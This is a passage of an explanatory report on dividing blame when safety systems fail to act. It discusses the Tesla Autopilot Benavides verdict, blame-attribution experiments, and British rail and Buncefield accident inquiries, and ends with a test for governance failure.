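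The evidence may have influenced the punitive award anyway. Missy Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. She was not on the jury, so this is an informed guess. If she was right, the jury awarded most of the $243 million to punish Tesla for a cover-up rather than for Autopilot's design.

### The appeal

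Tesla has appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858). It mainly argues that McGee alone caused the crash. The company told Judge Bloom that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It also argued that even if it was partly to blame, McGee's share should have been much closer to 100 percent.

Several business groups support Tesla, arguing in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Under Florida law, juries judge a design by the technology of the time when the product was made. Tesla says its tests of the top-rated 2019 cars showed that none would have avoided a collision in McGee's circumstances. At the start of the trial, Tesla's lawyers challenged the plaintiffs to name a car that would have stopped,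 but the plaintiffs never tried to name one.

This is a strong answer to the complaint about braking, although it addresses avoiding the collision, not reducing its force. It is a much weaker answer to the other two complaints, because Tesla's tests began with a driver who was already speeding towards a junction without looking. Geofencing and camera monitoring might have kept McGee from getting into that situation, and both were available in at least one 2019 car. Tesla said no car had all three features, but the plaintiffs did not need all three to show the design was defective.

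The business groups also argue that extra safety features have drawbacks. Braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop unnecessarily and be hit from behind. They say that if Tesla is liable because it offered Autopilot without further safeguards, it would have faced less legal risk by offering no driver assistance at all, which they call an "innovation tax".

The incentive is real, but the argument leaves out a risk that Autopilot adds. A system that steers for long periods gives people a reason to stop watching the road. A company that introduces that risk can fairly bear some responsibility for limiting it. The crash on Card Sound Road cannot show whether Autopilot prevented more harm than it caused.

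They also worry about hindsight. Seat belts went from a new invention in 1959 to a national requirement in 1968, and they warn that jurors may similarly judge a 2019 car by the standards of 2025. The warning is sensible in general, but two of the three features had been proposed before this crash. In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers limit where such systems work and monitor drivers better. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that Tesla did not respond. Tesla contends that NHTSA later rejected those recommendations. That would show that experts disagreed, but the problem had still been identified before the crash.

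Tesla's procedural argument may be the one that poses the greatest risk to the plaintiffs. Tesla argues that the court must order a new trial if the evidence was too weak on any one of the three theories the jury considered, because nobody can know which theory the jury relied on. The braking theory is the weakest. If the appeal court agrees with Tesla about both the rule and the braking evidence, the plaintiffs could lose a verdict that their other theories would have supported.

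Much of the appeal is about damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Florida law does not allow punitive damages when a manufacturer met industry standards and tried to reduce risks, or when somebody else was mainly to blame. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a case about the Delray Beach crash in which a Florida appeal court rejected such damages in 2025. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court hearing the appeal to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

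| Possible outcome | What Tesla would pay |
|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages fall to three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages fall to the same amount as that share | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| No punitive damages, and compensation falls as far as Tesla asked | About $23 million |
| The court rules for Tesla | Nothing |

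Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Tesla wants the cap based only on its own share of the compensation, which would make it about $128 million. If the court based the cap on the full $129 million, the $200 million award would be well under it. The percentage of fault could therefore affect punitive damages as well as compensation.

The plaintiffs argue that Tesla gave drivers a system that invited inattention, knew that they misused it, and left out safeguards against that misuse. They do not deny that McGee was reckless, but they dispute that he was the only cause, arguing that his recklessness was foreseeable and that Tesla had a record of it for this particular driver. Insurance Journal reported that Adam Boumel, one of their lawyers, welcomed Judge Bloom's decision in February and accused Tesla of refusing to accept responsibility from the start. The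 U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Jurors may also show omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than a failure to act that does the same harm. This bias favours a system that does nothing. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), Spranca, Minsk and Baron asked people about a tennis player who wants an opponent to eat food that will make him ill. Many thought it was worse for the player to recommend the food than to stay silent while the opponent ordered it, although the intention and the result were the same.

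If people applied omission bias to cars, they would blame an emergency brake less for staying off before a crash than for coming on and causing one. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), by Awad, Levine and colleagues, reports the main experiment on shared control. Participants read stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one in charge and one on standby who could override the first, and either driver could be a human or a machine.

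In the wrong interventions, the main driver was on a safe course until the standby driver took over and hit a pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the standby driver, whether human or machine. In the missed interventions, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing. Both drivers had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine.

People gave the machine on standby a blame score of 53.4 when the main driver was human and 68 when the main driver was another machine. Its omission was the same in both stories, so the gap of nearly 15 points suggests that people partly excuse a safety system when a careless human is present.

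The size of the effect is much less certain. The extra blame on humans was about 17 points in the first study but only 2.6 points in a representative sample of 2,000 people. Jurors come from the general population, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how a jury would react, and a bias of that size would rarely change a verdict.

The experiment also doesn't isolate omission bias. A wrong intervention involves one driver's mistake, while a missed one involves two, so a standby driver who does nothing may get less blame because the other driver shares it. Researchers would have to compare acting and not acting while keeping the number of drivers at fault the same.

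*Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (2022), by Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, reports a more worrying result. Participants judged crashes in which the automation failed and the driver had to take over at once. They recognised that relying on the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most, ahead of the vehicle and its manufacturer. Recognising this seems to have hardly reduced how much they blamed the driver.

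Other experiments appear to show the opposite. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado compared automated cars with human drivers who made similar mistakes. Participants took the difficulty of the situation into account for both, but blamed the automated cars more, even in situations that were harder for a machine.

In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues asked participants about a runaway train in a mine that is about to kill four people. A repairman or a repair robot can divert it so that it kills one person instead. Participants blamed the human more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, as omission bias would predict, but they blamed the robot more for doing nothing than for diverting it.

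The differences in design explain much of this disagreement.

| Experiment | What participants compared | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | A human and a machine who both make mistakes in the same car | The human |
| Beckers and colleagues | A driver, a vehicle and a manufacturer after the automation fails | The driver |
| Franklin and colleagues | A human driver and an automated car in separate crashes | The automated car |
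| Malle and colleagues | Acting and not acting when acting kills someone | The human for acting, the robot for not acting |

People can blame the human for a machine's mistake when the two share control of a car, but not when the machine drives alone. They may also expect a machine driving alone to drive better than a person. The mine dilemma also differs because diverting the train kills someone. People may hesitate to demand that of a human but expect a robot to save as many lives as it can. Braking for a pedestrian seldom involves such a sacrifice, so the mine dilemma alone does not show that people will always judge a machine harshly for failing to act.

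Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that blame followed norm violations whether the agent was human or machine. This may reconcile the other results, because people could all blame whoever breaks a norm and still reach different verdicts if they hold a driver, an automated car and a repair robot to different norms. If so, a jury's verdict would depend on what the jurors think each party was supposed to do. Tesla seems to have understood this, since it repeatedly reminded the court that McGee had accepted responsibility for watching the road.

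All of these experiments are simpler than a trial. Participants learn from the stories who made a mistake, whereas the jury in *Benavides* heard experts argue about it. Participants also often rate "the car" rather than the company whose conduct a jury must judge. Jurors who see evidence that engineers knew about a problem and left it alone may assign blame that participants reading about a malfunctioning machine would not. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would react too weakly to faults in automated cars. The *Benavides* jury did not, adding $200 million in punitive damages, but one verdict cannot show how juries behave in general.

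### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Critics of shared control worry about this pattern, which Elish named after a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

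The idea applies only when the person had limited control over what happened, so the blame was out of proportion to what they could have done. An operator who could easily have prevented an accident but did not try is at fault.

McGee seems to fit this description only in part. He was the nearest human, he received two-thirds of the blame, and Tesla's defence rested on his failures, but he had plenty of control. He chose the speed, held the wheel, knew that the car would not stop at the sign, and would have had about 11 seconds to respond if he had looked up. It would be hard to argue that his 67 percent share was too large, and Tesla's complaint that it was too small is at least as plausible.

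The driver did not shield Tesla from blame either. Tesla owes far more than its share of the compensation, and the plaintiffs drew the jury's attention to its design choices throughout the trial. The operator in the Tempe crash is a better example of a moral crumple zone. She was inattentive too, but Uber had removed other protections and left her to watch the road alone, and prosecutors charged only her.

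*Benavides* shows how a moral crumple zone could form. Before the trial, the parties agreed that McGee had been in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. The same would be true of nearly every driver in a crash involving driver assistance, because the manufacturer's engineers aren't in the car to take over. Anyone who considers only those last seconds will therefore blame the driver almost every time.

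Over the previous three months, Tesla was in a better position than McGee to prevent this kind of crash. It had recorded 23 strikeouts and could have changed the software for every such driver at once, whereas McGee could change only his own behaviour. A driver can be mainly responsible for a crash while the company is mainly responsible for leaving such crashes likely.

### Safeguards for dividing fault

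Anyone dividing fault can guard against this by writing down what each party could have done at several points before the harm, starting with the design of the system. For Autopilot, those points would include the NTSB's recommendations in 2017, McGee's purchase of the car in early 2019, each strikeout, and the moment he reached for his phone. The record should also state what each party knew at each point.

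It also helps to consider each missing safeguard separately. Geofencing, camera monitoring and wider braking differed in how common they were in 2019, in their side effects and in their chance of preventing the crash. If a jury answers separate questions about them, an appeal court can reject one finding and keep the others. Separate findings are also useful in an internal investigation, because a manager who reads that "the design contributed 33 percent" will not know what to fix.

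The experiment by Awad and colleagues suggests a quick check for bias. If an investigator has found a braking system only slightly at fault because the driver was on the phone, the investigator should ask how the system's failure would look if the main driver had been another machine. If the failure seems much worse, the driver's bad behaviour may have distracted the investigator from it. When the defendant is a rich or unpopular company, the investigator can check for the opposite bias by asking whether the same design choice would seem as bad if a small manufacturer with a good reputation had made it.

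No formula produces the resulting percentage, so it should not be treated as a measurement. Another jury could reasonably have chosen 25 or 40 percent instead of 33. At 25 percent Tesla would have owed about $32 million in compensation, and at 40 percent about $52 million. An investigator outside a court can give a range, or say only that both parties were at fault, the driver more so. A court needs one number, and it should at least settle that number before considering who will pay, how much they can afford and whether they deserve punishment.

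## When operators switch off, neglect or decline to buy protection

*Benavides* involved a driver and a manufacturer but no operating company, because George McGee owned the car he was driving. On a railway or at a fuel depot, a company usually buys the safety system, maintains it, writes the rules for its use and employs the people who work with it. If no system intervenes when danger arises, the company may have declined to buy one, neglected the one it had or let someone switch it off.

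To trace the inaction back through the company, an investigator can ask who knew that the system was unavailable, who had the power to stop the operation, what the rules required in the meantime, and what the company would have lost by stopping. Often the people who know about a fault are not the ones who can stop the operation. A driver may know that a warning device is not working but have no authority to cancel the train, while the controller who could cancel it does not know about the fault. In that case, the investigator should question the people who designed the reporting system. If the controller did know, and sent the train out to avoid a penalty for lateness, the controller bears much more responsibility, and so do the managers who set the priorities.

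### The duty to do what is reasonably practicable

The main British law on this subject is the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. It requires employers to protect, so far as is reasonably practicable, their workers (section 2) and anyone else their business affects (section 3).

The standard definition of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if this burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so a precaution is still compulsory when the burden only slightly outweighs the risk. The courts have never fixed how large the disproportion must be.

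Once prosecutors have shown that a company exposed people to a risk, the company must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. It cannot escape liability by blaming junior staff. The Court of Appeal's *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000) discusses an earlier case in which a steel platform collapsed and killed a worker. British Steel argued that the workmen had disobeyed instructions and that its senior management had taken reasonable care, but it lost because the duty was its own. Professor John Smith commented that the company had "to ensure, ie to make certain" that it exposed nobody to risk.

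This test is much easier to meet for a company that declines to buy a safety system than for one that owns a system and leaves it off. Buying a system can cost millions, so it may be arguable whether the benefit justifies the price. Using one the company already owns means a repair, a delay or a cancelled trip, which can hardly be grossly disproportionate to a risk of mass death. Neglect is even harder to defend because the company has usually not weighed the burden against the risk at all.

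### The Southall crash

At 1.15 pm on 19 September 1997, an express from Swansea to London Paddington hit a freight train that was crossing its path at Southall, in west London. The collision killed seven passengers and injured about 150 people.

The express, run by Great Western Trains, carried two systems that could have made up for an inattentive driver. The Automatic Warning System (AWS), which British railways had used since the 1950s, sounds a horn in the cab when the train approaches a signal at caution or danger, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond within a few seconds. Automatic Train Protection (ATP) monitors the train's speed and brakes if the driver is going too fast to stop at a red signal. Great Western was testing ATP for Railtrack, which owned the track. Both systems were off, and the driver, Larry Harrison, knew it. He was the only qualified person in the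 cab.

The signals worked. Harrison passed a green, then a double yellow and a single yellow, which both warn of a red ahead. He remembered seeing the green and then the red, but neither yellow. Clement (1999) reported in *Record fine over train crash* that Harrison had been packing his bag. The train averaged 116 mph over the last 3,600 metres, which took about 70 seconds. A working AWS would have sounded its horn at both yellows.

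The AWS was off because it was faulty. In *Firm's `catalogue of errors led to Southall crash'*, Linden (1999) reported the account that Ian Burnett, counsel to the public inquiry, gave on its closing day. Staff had noted the fault the evening before the crash, and it came back at Paddington the next morning.

An express of this type has a power car at each end, and only the one in front needs a working AWS. The fault was harmless on the way to Swansea because the faulty car was at the back, but it became dangerous when the train set off for London with that car leading. Burnett said the train should have been "turned" at Swansea so that the car with the working AWS led. The outward journey took nearly three hours, which was enough time to arrange this or to find a second person for the cab. Burnett believed the company had heard about the defect and had not acted on it.

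If Burnett was right, the people who could have kept the train from running in that condition had the information they needed. A weak rule made it easier for them to do nothing. From April 1978, British Rail banned AWS-fitted trains from entering service with the system isolated, at first with an exception for its Southern Region. By 1997, the newly privatised railway had no rule that stopped an express from running normally with its AWS isolated.

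At the inquiry, Great Western's counsel, Jonathan Caplan, accepted that the company was at fault but said that the whole industry had failed to appreciate how important AWS was. That is hard to believe, because the industry had banned the practice 19 years earlier. The old ban left some room for argument about faults that developed during a journey, but this fault had appeared the night before.

Harrison's counsel, Anthony Scrivener, said that nobody had warned Harrison of the danger or trained him to drive at full speed without AWS. This argument has some merit, because a driver who has heard the horn on every trip may come to rely on it without noticing, much as Joshua Brown seems to have relied on Autopilot. But Harrison knew that no horn would sound, and he did not need training to know that he should watch the signals.

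The inquiry's chairman, John Uff, reported in 2000 that the immediate cause was Harrison's failure to respond to the signals. He also held Great Western responsible for maintenance that had not repaired the fault, for failing to react when staff isolated the AWS, and for managing the ATP trial in a way that left ATP off. He held Railtrack responsible for the gap in the rules. As Burnett had urged, Uff did not focus entirely on the driver. He did not divide responsibility by percentage, but he identified the failures that each organisation had to correct.

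### Why no manslaughter case succeeded

Prosecutors charged both Harrison and Great Western with manslaughter. The case against Harrison collapsed, so no jury compared his conduct with the company's.

The case against the company failed on a point of law. On 30 June 1999, Mr Justice Scott Baker ruled that a court could convict a company of gross negligence manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was guilty of the offence. Prosecutors had charged only one employee, the train driver, who was not senior enough to meet that test.

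The Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal whether this was right. His counsel argued that Great Western had itself broken its duty to run a safe system, and that large companies should be as easy to prosecute as one-man firms. As a fallback, counsel suggested adding together minor management failures until they amounted to gross negligence. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter without evidence that an identified individual was guilty of it, according to *Attorney-General's Reference (No.2 of 1999)*, a summary from an association of London criminal solicitors (LCCSA, 2000).

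The old rule favoured large companies with poor communication, because spreading decisions among more people made a conviction less likely. If one manager knew about the fault, another could cancel trains and a third had planned the ATP trial, it might be impossible to find one person whose own negligence was gross. In a small firm, the owner might have filled all three roles, which would have made the firm easier to convict.

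After Scott Baker's ruling, and months before the appeal judges gave theirs, Great Western pleaded guilty to breaking section 3 of the 1974 Act, under which a company can be convicted even if no individual is guilty. The judge fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management". The fine was the highest under the Act at that time, but less than two days' turnover for a company that took £300 million a year. Louise Christian, who led the solicitors handling claims, called it "derisory and an insult" and thought £5 million more appropriate. The judge also criticised the chief executive, Richard George, for staying away from court, which George said he had done on legal advice.

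The Independent reported that the collapse of the case would speed up a new law already in preparation. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a court may convict an organisation if the way it managed its activities caused a death and amounted to a gross breach of its duty of care, provided that senior management played a substantial part. Prosecutors can therefore present the maintenance, the reporting and the ATP trial as one badly run operation, although they still need to show what senior managers did or failed to do.

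### Ladbroke Grove and the decision not to buy

On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains commuter service left Paddington, passed a red signal, SN109, at Ladbroke Grove and hit an express coming the other way. The collision and fire killed 31 people, including both drivers.

The commuter train had the Automatic Warning System (AWS), but a driver can acknowledge its horn and carry on. Automatic Train Protection (ATP) would have stopped the train. Thames Trains had decided against fitting ATP after a cost-benefit study found that the cost outweighed the benefit. British Rail had reached the same conclusion about a national scheme in the mid-1990s, estimating that it would cost more than £10 million for each death prevented, several times what the railway was then prepared to spend.

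In an invented example of such a study, a train company can buy a protection system for £10 million. The system would prevent one type of collision, which would kill 30 people, and the company values preventing a death at £2 million. If the study leaves out injuries and damage, the result depends on how likely the collision is during the system's life.

| Chance of the collision | Expected deaths prevented | Value of preventing them | Cost divided by value |
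|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 | £1.2 million | 8.3 |
| 5% | 1.5 | £3 million | 3.3 |
| 10% | 3 | £6 million | 1.7 |
| 20% | 6 | £12 million | 0.8 |

At 2 percent, the company has a reasonable argument that the cost is grossly disproportionate. The 5 percent case is the most open to legal dispute. At 10 percent, the system still costs 1.7 times what it is worth in money, but that is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the company should probably buy it.

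A company deciding whether to buy a £10 million safety system can weigh the price only against the chance of deaths the system might prevent. After a crash that kills 30 people, people compare the price with the deaths themselves, which the same company would value at £60 million. In *Edwards*, Asquith said that the employer must do the weighing "at a point of time anterior to the accident", so a court should use the chance of the deaths and not the outcome. A company can therefore act reasonably in declining to buy a system that would have prevented a later fatal accident.

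That protects a company only if it used the right probability. Drivers had passed signal SN109 at danger eight times in the six years before the crash. A study based on the average signal would miss this, and one that included it might move a company several rows down the table. An investigator should ask where the probability came from and whether anyone updated it when the record at a particular place got worse. Anyone who repeats the calculation for the remaining trains also has to include the crash as evidence, although it could have happened even if the old estimate was right.

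A company that rejects an expensive system still has a duty to look for cheaper precautions. At Ladbroke Grove, these included better driver training and making signal SN109 easier to see. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, mainly criticised the failure to take such precautions. He found that Thames Trains had inadequately trained its driver, Michael Hodder, who had qualified about two weeks before the crash, and he criticised Railtrack for failing to deal with SN109 despite its record. The criminal cases concerned similar failings, and neither company's guilt depended on the decision about ATP. A court fined Thames Trains £2 million in 2004 for failings in driver training, and another fined Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, £4 million in 2007.

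A railway has to put a price on lives when it chooses safety measures, because money spent on one precaution is not available for another that might save more people. People who lost relatives may still find this wrong. The stronger complaint is that passengers bore the risk while the company made the calculations and kept the savings. That is a reason for the company to publish its calculations and for someone independent to check them.

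### Neglect at Buncefield

Tank 912 at Buncefield had a gauge with three alarms and an independent high-level switch that should have shut off the petrol, but neither worked on the night of the explosion. Nobody had decided to do without this protection, and the site's managers did not know how long they had been without it.

According to the Competent Authority, the delivery began at 6.50 pm on 10 December 2005. At 3.05 the next morning, the gauge stuck and the reading on the control-room screen went flat. All three alarms depended on that reading, which was still below the levels that would have set them off. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 5.37 am, and the vapour exploded just after 6 am.

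The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and at other times called Motherwell, the contractor that maintained it. Motherwell fixed the symptom without establishing the cause and never asked why the calls kept coming. Nobody entered any of the 14 failures in the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

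Staff also knew by the first week of April 2004 that the switch then on Tank 912 did not work, but they kept using the tank, and Motherwell did not fit the new switch until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank ran without a working switch for at least nine months. An unreliable gauge or a disabled switch makes the other device more important, but no manager looked at the two together. Calculating how often a switch will fail on demand is of little use if the company does not know when the switch is out of service.

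The supervisors also had little power to stop the flow. They controlled only one of the site's three pipelines, and it was not the one filling Tank 912. To shut down the other two in an emergency, they had to telephone another terminal or send someone to a manual call point at the neighbouring site. Otherwise, the lines would shut down only if a high-level switch operated. Shortly before the explosion, the flow through one of these lines rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. At the higher rate, a tank with room for another 900 cubic metres would overflow in 60 minutes instead of 98.

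Staff at the depot worked under commercial pressure, though not under orders to cut safety. The depot handled four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring terminal had closed in 2002. Staff believed they had to give priority to the two outside pipelines, because slowing them might bring a financial penalty. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, up to 84 hours in a week, and handed over to each other in about 15 unpaid minutes. The operations manager offered to resign because of the pressure shortly before the explosion.

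Some of this pressure came from the workforce. Supervisors resisted hiring another colleague because they would have lost overtime pay. Managers had tried to recruit one anyway, but someone else resigned, and the joint venture's board was slow to approve a ninth post. The sentencing judge, Mr Justice Calvert-Smith, noted that prosecutors had not made cost-cutting a major part of their case. He blamed "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach to matters of safety". Investigators who look only for a manager's refusal to spend money could miss the causes of a disaster like this.

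### Fault along the supply chain

The switch passed from its designer, TAV, to an installer and then to a site operator, and any of them could have discovered the problem with the padlock. TAV had designed the switch to detect either high or low fuel levels, but the test lever needed to move down only when the switch was used for low levels. Tank 912 needed only a high-level switch, so the lower position served no purpose there and could disable the switch by accident. After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal. Because the fix was so simple, it is very hard to argue that a safer design had not been reasonably practicable.

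TAV knew that customers used its switches at dangerous sites but did not ask what this one was for. Motherwell's experienced staff did not ask what the padlock was for. The regulators thought that Motherwell should have been able to rely on TAV to explain the padlock, but also that Motherwell should have known better. Both views are reasonable, because a buyer may expect a warning from the maker, but an installer of emergency equipment should understand a part before fitting it.

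The site in turn relied on Motherwell. An independent audit in 2004 had recommended that the people supervising contractors have the competence that the risk of each contract required, but the site seems to have done little about it. Total assessed contractors on their personal protection at work but not on their technical ability. In its safety report, the site had also promised a formal review whenever it replaced critical equipment. Nobody carried one out when the new switch arrived, an obvious time to ask how the test lever worked.

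| Company | Part in the events | What it could have done | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAV Engineering | Designed and supplied the switch | Blocked the disabling position or explained the padlock | £1,000 |
| Motherwell Control Systems | Installed the switch, maintained the gauge | Asked what the padlock did and why the gauge kept sticking | £1,000 |
| Total | Ran the site from day to day | Tracked faults and checked its contractor's competence | £2.6 million |
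| Hertfordshire Oil Storage | Legal operator, a joint venture of Total and Chevron | Compared its safety report with the real site | £1.45 million |
| British Pipeline Agency | Ran neighbouring tanks | Made sure that its containment wall would hold liquid | £300,000 |

The companies had to pay about £8.4 million, including £4.08 million in costs, although HSE's *Buncefield response* gives the total as almost £10 million. The fines include penalties for pollution, and British Pipeline Agency's fine was only for where the fuel and firefighting water went afterwards.

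A company in a supply chain is no less at fault because other companies share the blame. TAV, Motherwell and Total could each have prevented the overflow alone, TAV by adding a pin, Motherwell by asking a question and Total by arranging a proper handover of the new switch. A company at the end of the chain can pass on the work of designing or testing a safety device, but it still needs enough expertise to judge what it receives, which the regulators call being an "intelligent customer". Total's failure was worse than the same failure by a small depot would have been, because Total could have drawn on the engineers of a large oil company.

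### The West Coast Railways prosecution

When protection lapses through neglect, investigators have no decision to find in the logs, because nobody made one. In the case of West Coast Railways, which runs steam trains on the main line, the decision was plain. On 7 March 2015, one of its trains passed a red signal in Wiltshire and stopped almost 700 metres beyond it, across a busy junction on the same main line as Southall and Ladbroke Grove. Nobody was hurt. Britain's rail accident investigators, RAIB, reported on the incident in *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016).

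The train had the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), a simpler system than ATP that Britain adopted for its whole network. TPWS should have applied the emergency brake, but the driver had told a colleague to turn it off, according to ORR's *Train operator fined for safety failings* (2016), the rail regulator's account of the prosecution. The equipment had begun to brake after the driver failed to acknowledge a warning for a temporary speed limit, and the crew wanted to avoid a stop. Turning it off kept the train moving but left it without TPWS protection at the next red signal.

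The driver, who had 40 years' experience, pleaded guilty to failing to take reasonable care and to misusing safety equipment. The court gave him a four-month prison sentence, suspended for 18 months. The company also pleaded guilty, under sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act, and had to pay a £200,000 fine and £64,000 in costs.

Convicting a company can be fair even when an employee deliberately broke a basic rule. ORR found that West Coast had no adequate procedures, training or monitoring to prevent deliberate misuse of TPWS. The chief inspector of railways, Ian Prosser, said that ineffective management "led to" the misuse. "Led to" slightly overstates management's role, since the driver had a choice and most drivers would have stopped. But a company that never checks whether its crews isolate the equipment cannot know how many of them do.

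The case also shows that it is much easier to prosecute for risk than for harm. The 1974 Act punishes a company for exposing people to danger, so prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone was hurt or that working equipment would have prevented an injury. They obtained convictions of both the company and the person in the cab. Prosecutors had not obtained both after Southall, where seven people died.

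### What an auditor should look for

The Competent Authority found that auditors who visited Buncefield before the explosion had checked whether the site had a safety management system but not whether anyone used it. Total's head office had issued a loss control manual, and the regulators thought that following it might well have prevented the disaster. A contractor had written the site's safety report, the board never scrutinised it, and parts of it described how the company hoped to run the depot, rather than how it did. It is better for an auditor to start with a safety device and work up through the management responsible for it than to start with documents like these, which will appear to be in good order.

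| Warning sign | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Staff keep clearing a fault that nobody has explained | Compare the contractor's call-outs with the site's fault log |
| Safety equipment stays out of service for weeks | For each isolation, find the start, the end and the person who approved it |
| Work never stops when protection fails | Count the isolations, then count the jobs delayed or cancelled because of them |
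| Staff trust a control that nobody has tested | Ask for a demonstration of the emergency stop |
| A contractor fits parts it does not understand | Ask the technician what each part does and what happens without it |
| People lack the time to report problems | Read the rotas and sit through a shift handover |

The third check is probably the most revealing. Suppose a railway records 60 isolations of its warning system in a year but no resulting delays or cancellations. Staff may have repaired every fault before departure, but more likely, trains ran without protection and everyone had come to see this as normal.

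A record that shows no faults also needs checking. The defect log at Buncefield did not show the gauge's faults because supervisors did not enter the ones they had cleared, and a manager reading it would have thought the gauge reliable. Physical evidence is harder to leave out. By March 1980, British Rail was sealing the isolating valve on some of its commuter trains in the working position. A driver who found a valve isolated and unsealed had to restore it and tell a supervisor. An auditor can count broken seals and compare them with the reports. A modern train's data recorder can serve the same purpose if somebody reads it even when nothing has gone wrong.

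Improvised aids can also show that staff distrust a safety system. Buncefield's supervisors kept an alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind them that a tank was nearly full. This was sensible, and any manager who saw the clock should have realised that the supervisors did not trust the official alarms. Statistics on slips, falls and protective clothing can hide such problems, because a site can have very few minor injuries and still be about to lose a tank. The regulators criticised Buncefield's safety management for concentrating on personal safety and giving too little attention to major hazards.

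An auditor should also ask what happens to the person who stops the job. If a supervisor believes the company will be penalized for slowing a pipeline, or a driver expects trouble for arriving late, a written right to stop work has little force. The auditor can ask when somebody last used that right, and then ask that person what happened afterwards.

Auditors should give the same attention to unfulfilled requests for protection, such as the Buncefield supervisor's request for a back-up switch. They should trace each request to whoever had the authority to approve it and ask to see the reasons for the answer. A company that weighed the cost against the risk will have a dated calculation that includes a probability someone can check. If nobody answered the request, the company has not shown that the protection was too expensive.

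## When non-intervention is a failure of governance

Governance fails when people with authority over a risk, such as directors, officials or regulators, don't decide how to control it, don't give someone the job, or don't check and correct the result. For example, if head office never answers a supervisor's request for a second switch, repairing the first one after a fire doesn't fix the main problem. Governance can fail even when every device works as its designers intended.

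A machine's inaction can be evidence of a governance failure but cannot prove one, because switches also break at well-run sites. The inquiries into Buncefield, Southall and similar accidents suggest a test with four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. People could have foreseen the danger from information available at the time.
2. They knew of an intervention that would work.
3. Someone had the authority to require it.
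4. Whoever had that authority did not decide whether to require it, did not check that it was working, or did not correct a fault they should have known about.

A random fault within a properly accepted failure rate is not a failure of governance. Suppose a depot's directors approve yearly tests of a switch after seeing a calculation that it will fail on about nine in 1,000 demands. Technicians carry out the tests, but the switch breaks three months after passing one and a tank overflows. The company may owe compensation, but its directors made a decision, checked the results and had no known fault to correct. It would be a failure of governance if nobody had chosen a rate or if the tests had lapsed.

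Most disputes will be about the fourth condition. A reasoned refusal counts as a decision, so Thames Trains did not meet the condition merely by declining to buy automatic train protection before the Ladbroke Grove crash. A regulator can meet it by never asking for the information it would need to decide, as Arizona did when it let Uber test self-driving cars without submitting a safety plan.

The test applies to offices before individuals, and it does not decide legal liability. A board can fail as a body even if none of its members did anything a court would punish.

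### Positive train control in the United States

Positive train control (PTC) automatically slows or stops a train when its driver does not. According to NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), PTC should prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through a track switch left in the wrong position.

The NTSB began recommending a forerunner of PTC in 1970, after two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut. It later investigated 154 accidents that it believed the technology would have prevented, the last in 2019 (NTSB, 2021). Those accidents killed 305 people, the magazine Trains reported.

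Congress acted only after a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, in September 2008 and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. A law passed the following month gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install PTC on many of their main lines. Congress later moved the deadline to 2018, and to 2020 for some railroads, as Transportation Today's *NTSB urges railroads to quickly complete positive train control implementation* explains. The railroads met the final deadline.

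After so many similar accidents, the danger was clearly foreseeable. The railroads' better argument was about cost. The 305 deaths over 50 years averaged about six a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, preventing all of them would have been worth about $60 million a year, plus the value of avoiding injuries and damage. The NTSB acknowledged, in a statement quoted by the workplace safety magazine ISHN, that railroads spent billions of dollars on PTC. The Federal Railroad Administration, which wrote the detailed rules, estimated in 2010 that the costs would be about 20 times the safety benefits.

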